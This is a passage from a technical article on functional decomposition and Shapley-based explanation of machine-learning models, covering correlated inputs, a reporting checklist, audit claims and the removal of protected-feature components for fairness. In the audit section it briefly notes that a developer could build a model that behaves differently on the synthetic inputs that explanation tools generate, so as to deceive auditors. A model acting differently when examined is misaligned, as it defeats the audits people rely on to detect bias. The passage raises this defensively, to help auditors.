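Ferrere and colleagues' models were close to additive. On the census data, main effects alone reproduced 91% of the variance in the trees' predictions and 94% in the neural network's. When a model has few interactions, another decomposition can move little into the main effects, which probably explains much of the agreement.

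When features are strongly correlated, decompositions can disagree even if an additive model fits the data well. For the running function with a correlation of 0.9, the generalized main effects reproduce more than 99% of the variance. Yet the marginal main effect of x1 is a straight line, while the generalized one is almost x1 + x1² − 1, so their slopes have opposite signs when x1 is below about −0.5.

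An analyst can check for this by measuring the additive fit twice, once on the real data and once after shuffling each input column separately. Shuffling removes the correlation but keeps each input's own distribution. In this example, the best additive fit explains over 99% of the variance on the real data but only 33% after shuffling. If the fit is high both times, the main effects should be similar across marginal and generalized decompositions. If it drops sharply, the main effects will probably depend on how the decomposition treats correlation.

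### What to report

Readers are unlikely to spot an unsuitable choice of decomposition from a chart. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with different Shapley explanations or none. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. But conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, and explanations with a zero baseline were significantly less likely to seem clear. Confidence and clarity are therefore poor guides to whether a decomposition suits the question.

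Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that explain individual predictions. It covers the model and output, the definition of the inputs, the reference, the value function, the sampling strategy, the mathematical properties of the method, approximation error and random seeds, a check that the explanation depends on what the model learned, a measure of accuracy or stability, and known weaknesses. They do not present it as an agreed standard.

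One of their examples is a TreeSHAP analysis of a credit model with 14 inputs and 1,000 reference rows. The sample report gives a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, and warns that the method may understate their joint effect. This is useful, but the reader still doesn't know whether the ranking would change under a conditional average. Rerunning the analysis with that average would show whether it does.

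A report on a decomposition therefore needs to include results under other choices and state which input combinations occur in the data. The table adapts the checklist to include these, using the example of the lender who approves only applicants with both a steady job and a clean record. It uses 10,000 hypothetical applications in the proportions given earlier.

| Item | What to state | Example |
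|---|---|---|
| Output scale | The number explained, and any second scale tried | The decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal |
| Inputs | Coding, grouping and binning | Job and record, each coded 0 or 1 |
| Reference | The baseline case or population, and why it suits the question | All 10,000 applicants, because the question concerns them |
| Treatment of correlation | Marginal, conditional or generalized, with the constraint | Generalized functional ANOVA |
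| Support | Empty and rare combinations | All four occur, with 1,000 applicants in each of the two rarest |
| Estimator | Software, sample size, seeds and error | Purification; the main-effect step for a job is 0.50, with standard error 0.01 |
| Index and order | How the report treats higher-order terms | All components shown; no Shapley values |
| Sensitivity results | Changes in sign, shape and rank | Step for a job: 0.5 marginal, 0.8 conditional, 0 to 1 across baselines |

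The last row should also cover the interaction. For an applicant with a job and a clean record, the sign of the interaction term depends on the decomposition, but the mixed difference is 1 under every decomposition, so the lender can safely report that the two inputs interact.

### What common audit claims require

"The model ignores this input" means that changing the input alone never changes the output. As earlier examples showed, an input can have a flat main effect or a Shapley value of zero even when the model uses it, and a nonzero conditional effect even when the model ignores it.

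An auditor can sometimes tell from a model's structure that it ignores an input, as when no tree in an ensemble splits on that input. Otherwise the auditor has to change the input in many cases while keeping the other inputs fixed. A single change in the output disproves the claim that the model ignores the input, but a sample without any changes only limits how common they can be. If 3,000 randomly chosen tests show no change, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such tests would show one.

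A developer might also try to deceive the auditor with a model that behaves differently on the unrealistic inputs that explanation software generates, as Slack and colleagues showed. So the auditor should also compare predictions for real people who differ in the protected feature but are otherwise similar.

The claim that two inputs do not interact requires every mixed difference in those inputs to be zero at all values of the other inputs, and it must name the output scale. A pairwise index of zero is not enough, as the example of the lender who requires two of three documents showed. The same sampling rule applies here. The auditor should also state whether the tests used combinations that occur in the data, because a zero mixed difference elsewhere may reflect only how the model extrapolates.

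"This input lowers the risk" can mean several things. If it means that raising the input never raises anyone's prediction and lowers some people's, the model must be monotonic in that input. If it describes an average, the auditor has to name the population and should report the smallest and largest changes along with the mean. If it describes one person, the auditor should change that person's input and query the model again rather than rely on a Shapley value.

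None of this evidence shows that the input actually lowers the risk. In the opening asthma example, hospitals may have treated patients with asthma more intensively. The auditor needs an experiment or a defensible causal model to claim that changing an input would change the outcome itself.

### Removing a protected feature's components

The claim that removing these components removes the bias needs the most support, because it depends on a particular decomposition, causal assumptions and a definition of bias. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* gives one version of this claim with a clear justification.

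Hiabu and colleagues assume that the protected features, such as sex, may influence the other inputs and that both groups of features influence the outcome. They then ask what the average output would be if someone set the other inputs to chosen values, which would remove the influence of sex on those inputs. This intervention does not change the distribution of sex, so the answer is the model's output averaged over the sexes in their overall proportions. In the marginal decomposition, this average equals the sum of the components that do not contain sex, so the analyst can obtain it by deleting the components that do, without retraining the model.

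A simulation by Hiabu and colleagues shows why leaving out the protected feature can fail. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Salary was one unit per weekly hour, plus 20 units for men. They regard the difference due to hours as legitimate and the extra 20 units as discrimination, so a gap of about 10 units should remain after the discrimination is removed.

| Median gap between men and women | Full model | Retrained without sex | Components with sex deleted |
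|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated salary | 29.79 | 29.79 | 10.57 |
| Adult census data | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Retraining did not help in the simulation, because working hours predicted a person's sex well enough for the new model to reproduce the whole gap. Deleting the components removed most of the discriminatory part. If half the people are men, the deletion turns an exact model of the simulated salaries into hours + 10, which predicts 50 for a man who works 40 hours and 40 for a woman who works 30.

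For the census data, deleting the components also left a smaller gap than retraining did, but a smaller gap is not necessarily better. The target in the simulation was 10, not zero, and nobody knows the true causal structure behind the census data, so there is no target to compare 0.05 with.

The main causal assumption is that the other inputs do not influence the protected feature. This is plausible for sex or ethnicity but less so for disability, which can result from a person's occupation. To interpret the result as the effect on actual salaries, the analyst must also assume that no unmeasured factor influences both working hours and pay.

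The method also depends on the model's predictions for uncommon cases, such as women who work typical men's hours. Since hours were such a good substitute for sex in the simulation, there were probably few of these women. If there were none, the data could not show how much of the gap was due to sex and how much to hours. The model might still give a reasonable answer, but it would be an extrapolation.

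Finally, the definition of bias has to match what the deletion removes. The method keeps any gap that arises through the other inputs. If an employer offered women fewer hours because of their sex, many people would consider the remaining gap of 10 unfair, but deleting components would not remove it. The result also depends on the output scale. Suppose that, for a certain job and experience, a hiring model gives men log-odds of 4 and women log-odds of 0, and that half the applicants are men. Deleting the components in log-odds gives all these applicants a probability of 0.88, while deleting them in probability gives 0.74. Both versions treat these men and women identically, but if the employer requires a probability of 0.8, only deletion in log-odds would lead to job offers.
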